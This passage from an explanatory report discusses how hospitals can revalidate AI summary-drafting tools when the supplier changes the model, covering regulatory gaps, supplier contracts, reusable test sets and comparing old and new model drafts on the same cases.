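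An AI product can be officially authorised without going through anything like a drug trial. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the American regulator, in which only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials and three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Unlike a drug, which keeps the same compound after its trial, a drafting tool may keep its name while the model inside it changes.

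### When the model changes

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises considering a new validation whenever a system's model, instructions, sources of information, permissions or user interface changes. A hospital can do this only if it knows about the change. In Groningen, the company that supplied the records system chose and maintained the model, and the hospital could neither replace it nor publish the model's instructions. A purchase contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of changes and, if possible, let the hospital keep the old version for a time.

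A reusable test set can be run again on each new model, which answers much of the objection that models now change so often that a test may be out of date before it ends. Harris and colleagues built one at the UK Health Security Agency partly so that the agency could keep assessing new models. They kept the answers to nine of the 16 tasks private, which makes it harder for a model to learn them in training. Test sets also need maintenance. Harris and colleagues dropped a published set of virology questions after other researchers found errors in it.

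The hospital can run the old and new models on the same 300 cases and compare the facts in their drafts. If the drafts differ in an important way for 40 patients, doctors need to examine only those 40 pairs, which might take 10 to 20 hours instead of 75 to 150. Errors that both models make will not show up as differences, but the original test already counted them. The hospital should set aside some cases that nobody uses to adjust the instructions, and regularly replace old cases. Otherwise staff may gradually tune the system to the test cases.

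A small change that passes this comparison may need only a brief silent run, but a new model that writes very differently may need the full procedure. That includes another test with doctors, because they will have learned to look for the old model's mistakes. If the provider withdraws the old version before that work is finished, the hospital must either use an untested model or go back to writing every summary by hand. The hospital therefore needs a provider that keeps each version available long enough for customers to test its replacement.
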